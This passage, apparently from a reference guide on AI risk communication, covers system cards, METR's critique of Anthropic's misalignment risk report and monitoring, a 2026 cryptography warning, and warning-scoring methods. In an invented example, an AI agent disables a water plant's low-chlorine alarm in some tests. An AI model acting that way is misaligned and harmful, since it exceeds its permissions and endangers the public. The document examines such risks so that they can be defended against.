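Companies also face commercial pressure when they decide how strict to be. On the day OpenAI announced the limits on Astra, Anthropic released models that would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, after customers complained about unnecessary refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* notes that both companies were preparing to go public. The drop in interruptions may only reflect fewer false alarms, but customers can't tell from the percentage whether it does.

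Some changes make a policy stricter, as when Google raised its security standard for misuse risks in April, and a developer should replace a test it finds misleading. But a company might decide a threshold is unreasonable only after its newest model has crossed it. Arden could reduce this risk by promising that any change will apply only to models whose testing begins at least 90 days later. California's SB 53 can also help, because it requires large developers to publish their reasons for a significant change within 30 days of making it, though it doesn't prevent the change.

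### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August risk report includes a long argument about misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company argued that its models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that their known faults were unlikely to cause great harm, and that serious unknown faults were very unlikely. It also expected its monitoring to limit the damage if something went wrong. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026.

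METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it based this mainly on the models being too limited to do catastrophic harm, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

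The difference in reasons matters more than the agreement. If good safeguards keep the risk low, the conclusion might still hold for the next model, but if the risk is low because the models are limited, the conclusion no longer holds once their abilities improve. Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 by the time the review appeared, and released Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks later.

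METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding such details can be reasonable, since they might help someone evade the monitoring. But people who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring, and they could not have discovered this themselves.

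Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the misalignment risk "low", up from "very low". A regulator that would act at a 2% risk can't tell from these words whether the estimate has crossed that threshold. If "very low" meant 0.01% and "low" means 0.1%, the risk has risen tenfold, but the regulator can still wait. If "low" means 3%, the regulator should already have acted.

### Whether anyone uses the cards

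There is little direct evidence on whether system cards change what readers do. Their length probably makes them less likely to. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, and even an enthusiast's review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, admits to skipping parts of it.

Researchers know more about the shorter cards on Hugging Face. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The change was associated with a moderate rise in downloads. This suggests that people notice the cards, but more downloads are not evidence of safer use.

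Many model cards contain little useful information about risk. Rao and colleagues found that few had a substantive section on risks, and that 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others. The share of cards with any such section fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024. When the team compared the risks in the cards with 869 real incidents, malicious use and misinformation accounted for the largest share of incidents, but developers seldom mentioned them. Large companies write much fuller cards, so these figures apply more to the thousands of smaller developers.

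### Proposed reporting standards

Several groups have tried to improve what system cards report. In August 2025, Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and produced a three-page template. Developers who follow the standard explain how each test relates to a real threat, how people performed on the same task, and what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The last of these would supply the number that Mowshowitz complained was missing.

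The AI Risk Report Card, which Wilson and colleagues proposed in 2026, is meant for people who can act on a risk. It would help them see how likely and how severe a harm is, and how uncertain the assessment is. The team has not yet tested whether readers find the card useful, but recommends doing so.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further because the report goes to a regulator with legal powers. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must send the AI Office its reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. If Anthropic's reason were that its models are too limited to cause a catastrophe, for example, it would have to describe what improvement would invalidate that reason. Officials could then watch for that improvement and be ready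 to ask for a new assessment. A hospital might not be able to do the same, because developers can remove sensitive details from the summary they publish.

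## A worked case of December 2026, the warning about encryption

A system card mostly covers what a developer's own model can do, but in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to deal with a danger in other people's computers. Describing that danger in full could have helped attackers.

Researchers at the two companies were testing unreleased models when they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, which gave the first public warning.

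| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes separate research on the newer encryption standards |
| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) urges operators of national security systems to move to those standards faster; Britain's cybersecurity agency and eight technology companies support the move |
| 3 December | The US standards agency tells organisations in general to speed up |
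| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they made the discoveries, and bring forward their own migration |
| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering limits on AI companies' cryptography research |

The public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic depends on mathematical problems that today's computers cannot solve in a useful time but a large quantum computer could. Post-quantum cryptography replaces this encryption with algorithms that run on ordinary computers and depend on different problems, which researchers believe neither kind of computer can solve.

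### What the NSA gave and what it withheld

The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own. Design & Reuse reprints the NSA's press release in *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*. The table combines the release with a joint statement from the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office. Matishak and Martin (2026) quote the statement in *Feds*.

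| Part | What the agencies gave | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | AI companies had made discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use | Which algorithms, how an attack works and what it would cost |
| Likelihood | No "immediate and widespread threat" | A probability, or when attacks might begin |
| Addressee | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems | Nothing |
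| Action | Six steps towards a named set of algorithms | The cost |
| Deadline | "Immediately" | A new date for finishing |

An accompanying advisory sets out the six steps, which gHale (2026) lists in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. In plainer words, they are:

1. List everywhere the organisation uses cryptography.
2. Move secure connections to TLS 1.3, a recent version of the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, with approved settings.
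3. Set up authorities that can issue post-quantum certificates, the files computers use to prove their identity.
4. Replace the old certificates and the keys that sign software.
5. Update software and firmware (the software built into a device) so that it can use the new algorithms.
6. Decide what to do about equipment that nobody can upgrade, and monitor it for weak cryptography.

The target is CNSA 2.0, a list of algorithms the NSA had already approved for these systems. An operator therefore knew where to start and which algorithms the finished system should use.

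### Why operators could act without knowing the flaw

Operators did not need to know the mechanism, because replacing all their older public-key algorithms would help no matter which one was weak. Suppose a defence contractor signs its software with RSA and protects its e-mail with elliptic curves, the two main families of these algorithms. The flaw might affect either family or both. The contractor has to replace both anyway, because a quantum computer could break them, so it can start without knowing where the flaw is.

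The replacement also has to be free of the same flaw. In their statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies explained that the new standards use different mathematics without the same weaknesses. This gave readers a reason to think switching would work, without telling them how to carry out an attack.

A warning can therefore specify a precise action instead of describing the danger, but only if the action works against every version of the danger that the recipient might reasonably imagine, and the recipient has some reason to take it. In this case, the threat from quantum computers already gave operators a reason. If the NSA had told them to abandon a technology that nobody had previously doubted, many would have demanded to see the evidence first.

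The warning's effect also depended partly on trust. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) says that much of the cryptography community distrusts the NSA. It therefore probably helped that the companies behind the discoveries endorsed the advice.

Anthropic had faced an easier version of the problem in July, when it published two other attacks that its models had found. One roughly halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, after 60 hours of work that cost about $100,000. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and released the full method in July because nobody was using the scheme yet. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw that immediately affected real systems. The December findings were not an immediate threat, but they concerned cryptography in use, and this time Anthropic kept the method secret.

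### What the instructions may have revealed

The NSA told operators what to look for but did not name the weak algorithms. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes the instruction, which singles out elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. On the day of the advisory, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) thought RSA might still be acceptable for a while. The advisory suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that operators cannot yet upgrade, which would be odd advice if RSA were the weak algorithm.

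This inference may be wrong. Garrett points out that the NSA typically approves only one algorithm of each kind, so an unapproved algorithm is not necessarily insecure. Matishak and Martin note that none of the algorithms the NSA told operators to find had been approved for national security systems. Still, a sender who wants to keep a danger secret should check whether an expert could work it out from the instructions.

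### What withholding cost

People without the details guessed at them. Garrett found that readers had taken the NSA's statement to mean "All cryptography is broken", "Everything is fine" or "It depends". Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been "briefed on something", and that people should assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Shostack (2026) writes in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack found unclear. Soghoian records two further views. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken in the cryptographers' sense of the word. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

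Markets also reacted, and Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported that bitcoin had reached a two-year low. Bitcoin relies on 256-bit elliptic curves to prove who owns the coins, so holders had reason to worry. But the price might have fallen further if the NSA had named those curves, so the drop was not necessarily due to the NSA's secrecy.

Operators also could not rank their systems by danger, which is a less visible problem. Suppose the contractor has ten equally important systems, five using RSA and five using elliptic curves, and can convert one a month. If the contractor knows that only elliptic curves are weak, it can convert those five first, leaving them exposed for an average of three months. If it has to choose the order without knowing which type is weak, the average is five and a half months.

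Migration also does not protect data that somebody has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read it later. A company whose encrypted files were copied in 2024 might need to change passwords or warn customers if the files were encrypted with one of the weak algorithms, but it cannot tell from the six steps whether they were.

The case for keeping the method secret is strong, since attackers could have used it long before most organisations had migrated. The case for withholding the algorithms' names is weaker. Naming them would have shown rival laboratories where to direct their computing power, but within hours Valsorda published a plausible answer on a blog that attackers can also read. If that guess is right, the secrecy mainly left cautious organisations unsure which algorithms were affected, and if it is wrong, some of them may be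 fixing the wrong systems first.

Even fewer people may learn about future discoveries. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who described sweeping limits on the companies' research. According to Soghoian's account of the Reuters report, the NSA had already halted that research, and its proposed rules would require security clearances and give the agency a "first look" at findings. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that looking for weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that laboratories outside the United States can find them too.

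### Two stories about Anthropic in one week

The research Anthropic published on 30 November was about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic considered the results theoretical, with no practical consequences for today's systems, but they lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice these standards use. Two days later, the NSA told operators to move quickly to those same standards.

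A busy reader could easily have combined the two stories and concluded that AI had broken the replacement encryption. The sensible response would then be to wait, but the NSA wanted a faster move to it. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the advisory as following Anthropic's lattice research, and Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the agencies were referring to that research.

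On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Its statement covered the lattice papers but, as Soghoian observes, apparently not the undisclosed findings. The two companies did not say until 5 December that their findings were unrelated to the papers and left the new standards unaffected. The agencies could have said this in the original warning without revealing anything about the flaw.

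### "Immediately"

The R Street Institute, a US think tank, supports the migration but criticises how the NSA announced it. Its *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) argues that the word "immediately" fits badly with steps that will take months or years. Operators can change some settings at once, but cannot issue new certificates until they have set up the authorities to issue them. The institute fears that readers will take "immediately begin" to mean "immediately finish" and cause outages by installing algorithms on equipment that cannot handle them.

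Operators may also struggle to buy what they need. The institute cites a consultancy that, as of September, had counted only 16 post-quantum implementations with FIPS 140-3 certification, the US government's approval for cryptographic products. Even a contracting officer who fully accepts the warning therefore has few products to choose from.

The NSA's defenders could reply that it asked operators to "immediately accelerate" the transition, which they can do by starting an inventory. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but the headline called for an "Immediate Transition", and many people read only the headline. The NSA could have avoided the ambiguity by giving each step its own date:

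> Starting today, stop buying routers whose built-in signing keys you cannot replace. Send us your inventory by 31 January. Test the new certificates on a spare system by 30 April, and do not switch a live system to them until they have passed.

The first of those invented instructions concerns a decision operators were already about to make. Under existing rules, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and Otto notes that the advisory came 30 days before that date. A device bought in December could keep its old cryptography for years, so delaying an order by a month might prevent an expensive replacement.

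### What the government already required

The NSA was speeding up a migration that was already under way. President Trump had signed an executive order on it in June 2026, and two days later the White House budget director sent civilian agencies detailed instructions (Vought 2026, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives the separate dates for national security systems.

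| Systems | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies | Submit a migration plan | 22 October 2026 |
| Civilian agencies' most important systems | Use post-quantum methods to agree secret keys | End of 2030 |
| The same systems | Use post-quantum signatures | 2031 |
| Civilian agencies' remaining systems | Complete the migration | 2035 |
| National security systems | Buy only quantum-resistant products | From 1 January 2027 |
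| National security systems | Complete the migration | 2035 |

R Street says that any agency that needed the advisory to prompt an inventory must have ignored both the executive order and the budget office's instructions. The criticism about the instructions is misplaced, because they exempt national security systems, whose operators were the NSA's main audience. But those operators had their own deadlines, and the NSA had announced new resources for them in October.

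The warning could be so specific largely because of this earlier work. NIST had spent ten years choosing the new algorithms, and officials had already decided who should adopt them and in what order. When the AI companies reported their findings, the government could point to an existing plan. Few other AI dangers can be addressed by replacing the vulnerable technology with something already available.

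### What has followed so far

By 7 December the warning had produced statements and a few commitments. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, promised to help others migrate but gave no date. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Unlike the signatories of the August letter on cyber defence, they set a deadline for themselves. NIST also plans to publish earlier dates for retiring the old algorithms, according to Soghoian.

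None of this is a completed migration. Several figures could later show whether one is happening.

| Figure | Starting point | What would suggest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum certificates in use | None among one security company's customers, where 95% were RSA-2048 | A steady rise during 2027 |
| Certified post-quantum implementations | 16 in September 2026 | Enough for buyers to compare several suppliers |
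| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | Migration planned for several years ahead | Both finish by 30 June 2027 |
| Civilian agencies' most important systems | Due by the end of 2030 | Many finish well before the deadline |

The first starting point comes from the chief executive of the security company Artemis, whom gHale quotes, and its customers may not be typical.

Even a rapid rise would not all be due to the warning. The June order was already pushing agencies to migrate, and Google had set a 2029 target. Anthropic and OpenAI are poor test cases because they know what the flaw is and are responding to the danger itself. Better evidence would come from a bank or hospital that received no briefing, did not plan to migrate before 2030, and changed its plans after reading the six steps.

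## Testing a warning before and after it is issued

A sender can find many of a warning's faults before issuing it by scoring the draft and showing it to a few intended recipients. A bank's migration plans may eventually show whether the encryption warning worked, but by then it will be too late to improve the wording.

### Scoring actionability with the PEMAT

Health educators have a tested way of scoring whether readers can act on a text. *The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) and User's Guide* (Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach, 2013) describes a checklist, written for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, that gives leaflets and videos separate scores for understandability and actionability. A text gets a point for identifying an action if it says "Make sure your children wear helmets every time they ride a bike", but not if it says only "Ninety-one percent of bicyclists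 killed in 2009 weren't wearing helmets", because readers then have to work out the action for themselves.

A printed text can earn one point on each of seven actionability items. Its score is the percentage of applicable items that earn a point. AHRQ tells raters to award a point only if the text meets the standard nearly all the time, and to ignore what they already know about the subject. The table applies the items to the newspaper's message about hospitals and the agency's message about the Tallow records system.

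| Item, in brief | Newspaper | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies at least one action | 0 | 1 |
| Addresses the reader directly | 0 | 1 |
| Breaks the action into explicit steps | 0 | 0 |
| Provides a tool, such as a checklist, if one would help | 0 | 0 |
| Explains how to do any calculations | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Explains how to use any charts or tables | Not applicable | Not applicable |
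| Uses pictures if they would make the action easier | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0% | 40% |

The agency loses a point on steps because the PEMAT guide also rejects "Check your blood sugar level" unless the leaflet explains how. In their tests, the PEMAT's developers counted a text as actionable only if it scored at least 70%, a cutoff they admitted had no empirical basis. But the PEMAT is for patients, who may need a picture to use an inhaler, while a head of IT already knows how to install an update.

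The developers also checked whether different people would give the same scores. Two raters with the guide but no training scored 46 leaflets and videos, and agreed on 82% of the actionability ratings on average. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Two statistics that correct for this averaged 0.58 (Cohen's kappa) and 0.75 (Gwet's AC1), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In a later study, *Interrater reliability of the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT)* (Vishnevetsky, Walters and Tan, 2018), two people rated each of 110 materials, and the median AC1 for actionability was 0.93.

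In the developers' test, the item with the lowest kappa (0.35) was whether the text identifies an action at all. The raters agreed on 74% of the materials, but that kappa implies they would have agreed on about 60% by chance. If two people with a manual can't reliably agree on whether a leaflet asks for anything, a sender should not assume that a request is obvious to its readers.

The developers then tested 12 of the materials on 47 adults. For materials with high actionability scores, people correctly answered 76% of the questions about what to do, compared with 63% for materials with low scores. The test did not measure whether people later acted on what they had learned.

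### Coding messages for missing contents

Researchers who study phone alerts use a simpler method. They sort each message's statements into the five contents and mark any that are missing. For example, *The Warning Lexicon* breaks down a New York fire template that tells people nearby to avoid smoke and close their windows. The template includes a hazard, a location and guidance, but no source or time.

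When Olson and colleagues coded a decade of alerts this way, 71% included guidance and 39% included a time. But an alert counted as including a time even if it gave only the hour it expired, and only 14% told people when to act. Checking only whether an element is present can therefore make alerts look more useful than they are.

The team also found that 21% of alerts with a 360-character limit were complete, compared with 3% of those limited to 90 characters. More space probably helped, but most of the longer alerts were still incomplete.

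### Asking recipients to read the draft

A coder can see that an instruction is present but may not know that the recipient has no authority to follow it. Shoemaker and colleagues warn that a high score does not guarantee success, and recommend trying the text on some patients. *Step 5*, part of a US National Cancer Institute guide for writers, suggests checking whether readers understand what the text recommends. McGee, in *Toolkit for Making Written Material Clear and Effective*, takes 19 chapters to explain how to collect and use readers' feedback. A sender with only an afternoon can give the draft to a few intended recipients and ask:

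- What would you do next?
- Who would do it?
- What would stop you?

The readers should answer in their own words before the sender explains anything. A yes-or-no question such as "Would you install the update?" is worse, because most people will say yes to be polite.

Suppose the agency has five heads of IT read its draft and learns of problems that aren't visible in the text. One says she would call her supplier, which runs the server, so the agency should also warn suppliers. Another would leave the job to a deputy who is on holiday until Monday. A third cannot take the login page offline without the medical director's permission, so the agency adds a short paragraph for him to forward to the director.

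Even a small test can find common problems. If a problem affects 30% of recipients, the chance that at least one of five readers has it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If it affects 10%, the chance is only 41%. Testing the draft on five people, revising it and testing it on five others is usually better than showing the same draft to all ten.

Some recipients are hard to recruit as test readers. The head of an AI company is unlikely to comment on a draft warning to that company, but a former executive could review it instead and might know who has to approve a delay. If the draft describes an unrepaired flaw, the sender can remove the product's name or show the draft only to people who already know about the flaw. Test readers may still misjudge what they would do when the real warning arrives, but asking them about obstacles at least makes them think about it.

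### A scoring form for AI warnings

Neither the PEMAT nor the coding of phone alerts covers whether the addressee has the authority to act or how to check whether they acted. The form below, written for this reference, covers both, but nobody has tested it.

| Part | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | No specific harm | One or two of: the harm, how it would happen, how likely it is | All three |
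| Addressee | Nobody, or everybody | A type of organisation, such as "AI companies" | A named person or body with the authority to act |
| Action | None, or one that nobody could observe | An observable action that lacks a first step or a sign of completion | An observable action with both |
| Time | No date, or only "soon" | A date for acting or for replying | A date for each |
| Source | Anonymous | Named, without evidence | Named, with evidence the addressee can examine |
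| Check | None | The addressee reports its own progress | Somebody else will check on a stated date |

It is better to keep the scores separate than to add them up. A warning could score 10 out of 12 even if it included no request for action. A total would also weight the six parts equally. There is no good basis for that or any other weighting, because Sutton and colleagues found that the effect of an omission varied with the hazard.

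### Rewriting a vague warning

An invented university laboratory publishes this:

> AI agents are taking control of critical infrastructure without adequate safeguards. The consequences could be catastrophic. Industry and government must work together to make these systems safe before it is too late.
>
> The Control Systems Lab, Eastmere University

The lab gets one point for giving its name and nothing for the other five parts. Its researchers know far more than they have written, because they have been testing an agent that water companies use. They could write to one of those companies instead:

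> This warning is from the Control Systems Lab at Eastmere University to the head of operations at Larkfield Water. The AI agent that runs your treatment works can switch off the low-chlorine alarm. It did so in 6 of 200 tests on a copy of your software, after we told it to reduce the number of alarms. At a real works, people could drink unsafe water before your staff noticed. The test logs are attached. Please remove the agent's permission to change alarm settings at all 14 works by 5 p.m. on Friday 12 March, starting with Millbrook, your largest. The change is complete when the agent gets an error message if it tries to change an alarm at any of them. Your operators will then have to change alarm settings themselves, which should take about 20 minutes a day at each works. Please tell us by Wednesday 10 March whether you will do this, or why not. The water inspectorate will test the permissions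 on Monday 15 March.

| Part | Before | After | What the lab changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 0 | 1 | It described the harm and how it would happen |
| Addressee | 0 | 2 | It wrote to the person who controls the agent's permissions |
| Action | 0 | 2 | It asked for one change, with a place to start and a way to tell when it is done |
| Time | 0 | 2 | It gave a date for the reply and another for the change |
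| Source | 1 | 2 | It attached the logs |
| Check | 0 | 2 | It arranged for the inspectorate to test the permissions |

The danger still gets only one point. The agent switched off the alarm in 3% of tests, after a particular instruction, but the lab does not know how often Larkfield's operators give that instruction. The lab should ask the company for that figure rather than make up a probability to improve its score. The company may not need the probability anyway, because the precaution would take operators less than five hours a day across all 14 works.

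The reply is due two days before the change so that the lab has time to answer questions or contact the inspectorate if the company refuses. The lab also had to speak to the inspectorate before writing, because threatening an inspection that nobody had arranged would damage the lab's credibility.

The new letter covers much less than the original statement, which concerned all critical infrastructure. The lab can cover more by also writing to other water companies and by asking the agent's developer to find out why the agent switches off alarms. Each of those letters should request a specific action by a specific date. If the lab thinks nobody should let AI agents run water supplies at all, it should ask the regulator for a ban instead.

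### Measuring what happens afterwards

Suppose the lab sends similar letters to 200 water companies. It can record how far each one gets on a ladder of five outcomes.

| Outcome | Evidence | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The head of operations confirms reading the letter | An automatic receipt may show only that a mail server accepted it |
| Answered | A written reply | The reply may be a polite acknowledgement |
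| Decided | A dated instruction to staff | Managers may later withdraw it |
| Carried out | An inspector finds that the agent cannot change an alarm | The inspector may visit only the best-run works |
| Harm reduced | Fewer incidents of unsafe water | Incidents are rare and have other causes |

These records help the lab decide what to fix. If only 20 companies received the letter, the lab needs better addresses. If 150 received it and 20 answered, the request or the evidence may be weak. If 100 decided to act but only 30 finished, they may need technical help. The lab should still check the companies that did not answer, because some will have made the change without writing back.

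### Estimating what the warning caused

If 38 of the companies make the change, the letter may not be the reason for all 38. Some may have been planning it already, or may have read about the problem in the news.

The best way to measure a warning's effect is to choose at random who gets it first, as the Heartbleed researchers did. The lab could write to 100 companies on 1 March and the other 100 on 15 March. Suppose that by 14 March, 38 companies in the first group have removed the permission, compared with 12 in the second. The letter's estimated effect is 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 37. About 12 of the 38 would probably have removed the permission without the letter.

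If some companies still waiting for the letter hear about it from a competitor and act on it, the comparison will underestimate the letter's effect.

Holding back a warning to run an experiment can be unethical, particularly if the danger is immediate. But a small team that has to telephone 200 companies cannot reach them all on the first day, so it can call them in random order without delaying the work. A team that can warn everyone at once can randomise the wording instead. That would show which version works better, but not how well either works compared with no warning.

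Senders who cannot randomise can compare the companies they warned with similar ones they did not. If the share with the safeguard rose from 20% to 50% among warned companies and from 15% to 30% among the others, the warning's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 15 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the warning. The assumption fails if, for example, the sender warned the companies that were already most worried.

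A warning to a single AI developer has no comparison group, so the best evidence of its effect is usually the developer's dated internal records, such as minutes, budgets and engineers' work tickets. Suppose a researcher sends a warning letter to a hypothetical developer, Arden, on 1 February, and Arden switches off its model's hacking tools on 10 February. The warning probably caused the change if an engineer opened the ticket for it on 2 February and attached the letter, but probably didn't if a ticket from 20 January had already scheduled it.

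Outsiders seldom see such records, but an auditor or regulator might. The researcher can also ask Arden to say in its reply whether it had already planned the change and, if so, to give the plan's date. Arden might falsely say yes to avoid looking careless, so a copy of the dated plan is better evidence than its word.

### Why prevented harm leaves little evidence

The last step of the ladder is the hardest to measure. Suppose a water company has a 3% chance each year of supplying unsafe water without noticing, and the safeguard halves that chance. The company would most likely have no incident either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to follow about 1,500 companies with the safeguard and 1,500 without it for a year. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so researchers can't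 run such a study on them.

The lab can instead multiply two quantities that are easier to measure. If its letter leads an extra 26 companies in every 100 to act, and the safeguard lowers each one's annual risk of an incident by 1.5 percentage points, the letter prevents about 0.39 incidents a year per 100 companies (26 × 0.015). The estimate is only as accurate as the 1.5-point figure, which would have to come from tests of the safeguard.

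Near misses can also help. Once Larkfield has removed the permission, its software can log each failed attempt by the agent to change an alarm. Nine failed attempts to switch off the low-chlorine alarm would show that the danger exists outside the laboratory. They would not mean that the company had avoided nine poisonings, since chlorine levels may have been normal each time.

Without such records, a successful warning can look like a false alarm. Before 2000, programmers around the world spent years repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated. Sceptics note that countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. This doesn't settle the argument, because those countries used software that American companies had already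 repaired.

### What a form can and cannot be used for

A sender can use a scoring form to find what is missing from a draft, or to compare two drafts that make the same request. The form is a poor way to compare different requests, because small, easy ones tend to score best. "Change the password on this server by Friday" could get full marks, while a proposal for an international treaty might lose marks because its first step is hard to specify.

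The important request may still be the better one to make, even if it is less likely to be accepted. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of agreeing to a measure that would remove 1% of a risk, and governments have a 3% chance of agreeing to one that would remove half of it. The easy request removes 0.6% of the risk on average (0.6 × 1%), and the hard one removes 1.5% (0.03 × 50%). The sender should choose the request first and use the form only to improve how they make it.

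A low score can also be justified. The NSA would lose a point for not explaining the danger in its encryption warning, but it had good reasons to keep the method secret. A high score does not make a warning true, since a leaflet that gave patients clear steps for taking the wrong dose could score 100% on the PEMAT.

This reference's form is a checklist based on research into other kinds of warning, and nobody knows whether warnings that score well on it change more decisions. Researchers could test this on the NTSB's old safety recommendations, which have recorded outcomes. They would score a sample without seeing the outcomes, then check whether recipients were more likely to carry out the higher-scoring ones. They would need to compare recommendations of similar cost, because otherwise the higher-scoring ones might be carried out more often only because they were easier.

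Rejecting warnings from people who see a danger but no remedy would be the worst use of the form. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System without proposing a remedy. Experienced analysts read the reports and alert the organisations that can deal with the hazards. An AI company could similarly accept any report that describes a danger, even if every other box is blank, and give a named member of staff two days to fill in the rest.
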